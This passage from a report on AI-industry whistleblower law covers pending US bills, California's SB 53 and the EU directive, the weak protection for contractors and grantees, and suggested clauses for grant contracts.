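No federal law yet specifically protects AI company staff. The strongest proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. This standard is much broader than California's because it has no minimum number of deaths.

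In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress regularly passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote (*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower rules.

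Sayidali and colleagues support the bills but find gaps in them. The bills would stop a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against a whistleblower, but would not penalize it for making her sign one. Such an agreement still frightens people who don't know that no court would enforce it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, already treats merely imposing such an agreement as a violation, and one of its cases led to an $18 million penalty. The bills are also unclear about equity. Shares in a private company are hard to sell except in sales that the company organizes, so the company can badly hurt a former employee by excluding her from those sales, even if it lets her keep all her shares.

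Another bill could weaken California's SB 53. Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. It would set national safety rules for AI companies and bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 as a target and lists no whistleblower section in the bill.

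The bar does not mention retaliation and preserves state laws that apply to all industries, so California's general whistleblower law would probably survive. But if SB 53's duties to publish a safety plan and report incidents disappeared, most of the AI-specific breaches that employees can now report would no longer be breaches.

Progress has been slow. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

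### Danger, lawbreaking and bad strategy

These laws protect people who warn about certain dangers or breaches of law, but most criticism of a funder is about other things. A researcher may think that her company is releasing models too quickly, that its safety plan is weak, or that a foundation gives too much money to its friends. These criticisms can be true and important even if no one has broken a law.

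| What the researcher says | SB 53 | EU directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The company skipped a test that its published safety plan requires" | Yes, to an authority or the right person inside | Yes, if this breaches the AI Act | Probably |
| "This model could help someone make a biological weapon" | Yes, for safety staff, if the danger is large enough | Only if the company has also breached a legal duty | Yes |
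| "The company is racing its rivals and should slow down" | No | No | No |
| "The company's research agenda won't work" | No | No | No |
| "The foundation wastes its money" | No | Normally no | No |

Careful wording can get some complaints more protection. "We are moving too fast" has none, but if the company skipped the tests in its own plan, an employee can report that to the attorney general. She still can't safely publish the wider argument. Timnit Gebru's paper on language models would fit none of these laws well.

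### Grantees, contractors and unpaid testers

People who are not employees have the weakest protection in the United States. California's legislators removed contractors from SB 53 before passing it, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, though AI companies use contractors for important safety work. LawAI suggests that a contractor who has long worked full-time for one company might persuade a court that she is an employee, but a contract that settles her status in advance would be much safer.

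The defense bill amendment would cover contractors. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the Grassley bill itself might not cover evaluators whom companies hire to test their models. None of the federal proposals would cover academics who test models without pay, and a company can usually silence them by closing their accounts.

Researchers with federal grants are somewhat better protected. Existing law covers employees of federal contractors and grantees who report serious mismanagement, lawbreaking or dangers to the public in connection with the funded work. According to FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*, both houses of Congress had passed bills to extend this protection but still had to reconcile them. The House bill would protect former employees and people who refuse to break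 the law, and would stop secrecy agreements from waiving these rights.

A researcher with a grant from a private foundation has no comparable protection in the United States. In Europe she may count as self-employed, and the directive forbids cancelling a contract for services in retaliation, but a court would have to decide whether a research grant is such a contract. Even then, the directive would protect her only if she reported a breach of law, so in either place her main protection has to come from the grant agreement.

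### Clauses worth writing into a grant or contract

The wording below is a starting point for a lawyer. Several of the promises adapt the European directive to cover opinions as well as reports of lawbreaking.

1. If the funder declines to renew this grant for any reason, it will pay the researcher's full costs for two more years.
2. The researcher may publish any finding or opinion, including one about the funder, its donors or a company in which they hold shares. The funder may read a draft 30 days in advance, but only to point out confidential information.
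3. The funder will not respond to a finding or opinion by cutting its support, withdrawing access to models or computing, giving a bad reference, or urging anyone else not to hire or fund the researcher.
4. If the funder does any of these things within two years of public criticism, it must prove that it would have done so anyway.
5. The researcher may take a dispute to court or to an arbitrator whom both sides have chosen. The funder will keep paying until the decision, which she may publish.
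6. The researcher may enforce these promises herself, even if the funder pays the grant to her employer.
7. No later agreement, including a severance agreement, can remove these rights.

The promise of two more years' pay is worth the most because it takes effect whatever the funder's reasons were. Any promise that depends on the funder's motive can be disputed, since a funder can nearly always say that its priorities have changed. If a researcher can get only one of the seven promises, she should ask for the two years' pay, or for one year's if the funder objects to the $500,000.

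Letting the researcher choose between a court and an arbitrator keeps the advantages of both. Sang Hea Kil got her job back at San José State through arbitration. But companies also use compulsory private arbitration to keep disputes out of public view, and the Grassley bill would stop them from forcing whistleblowers into it.

Company employees need two further promises from their employer. The first is to list the outside organizations, such as named evaluators, with which they may discuss safety findings, and to describe what they must leave out. This would make it much harder for a company to allow such conversations in practice and later call them misconduct, though it would not settle every dispute about confidentiality. The second is not to cancel their vested equity, or exclude them from a share sale open to others, because of anything they say.

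Few companies will agree to all these terms for one new employee. A senior researcher with several offers has the best chance, and a group of staff who ask for the same terms together may do better still. A foundation can put the clauses into its standard grant agreement without waiting to be asked, which also helps junior researchers who would be afraid to raise the subject.

### Signs that protection exists only on paper

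Some of these have innocent explanations, but a researcher who notices two or three should assume she has less protection than the funder claims.

- The promise of independence is in a blog post or a statement of values, and the contract says nothing about it.
- The funder welcomes "constructive" criticism and decides for itself what is constructive.
- The donor has announced an endowment but pays it in yearly installments.
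- The confidentiality clause covers everything the researcher learns at work and lists no exceptions.
- Complaints go to somebody who reports to the person she would be complaining about.
- The policy protects "employees", and she is a contractor or a fellow.
- The bridge fund gets most of its money from the field's largest funder.
- Nobody can name a person who criticized the funder in public and then had a grant renewed.
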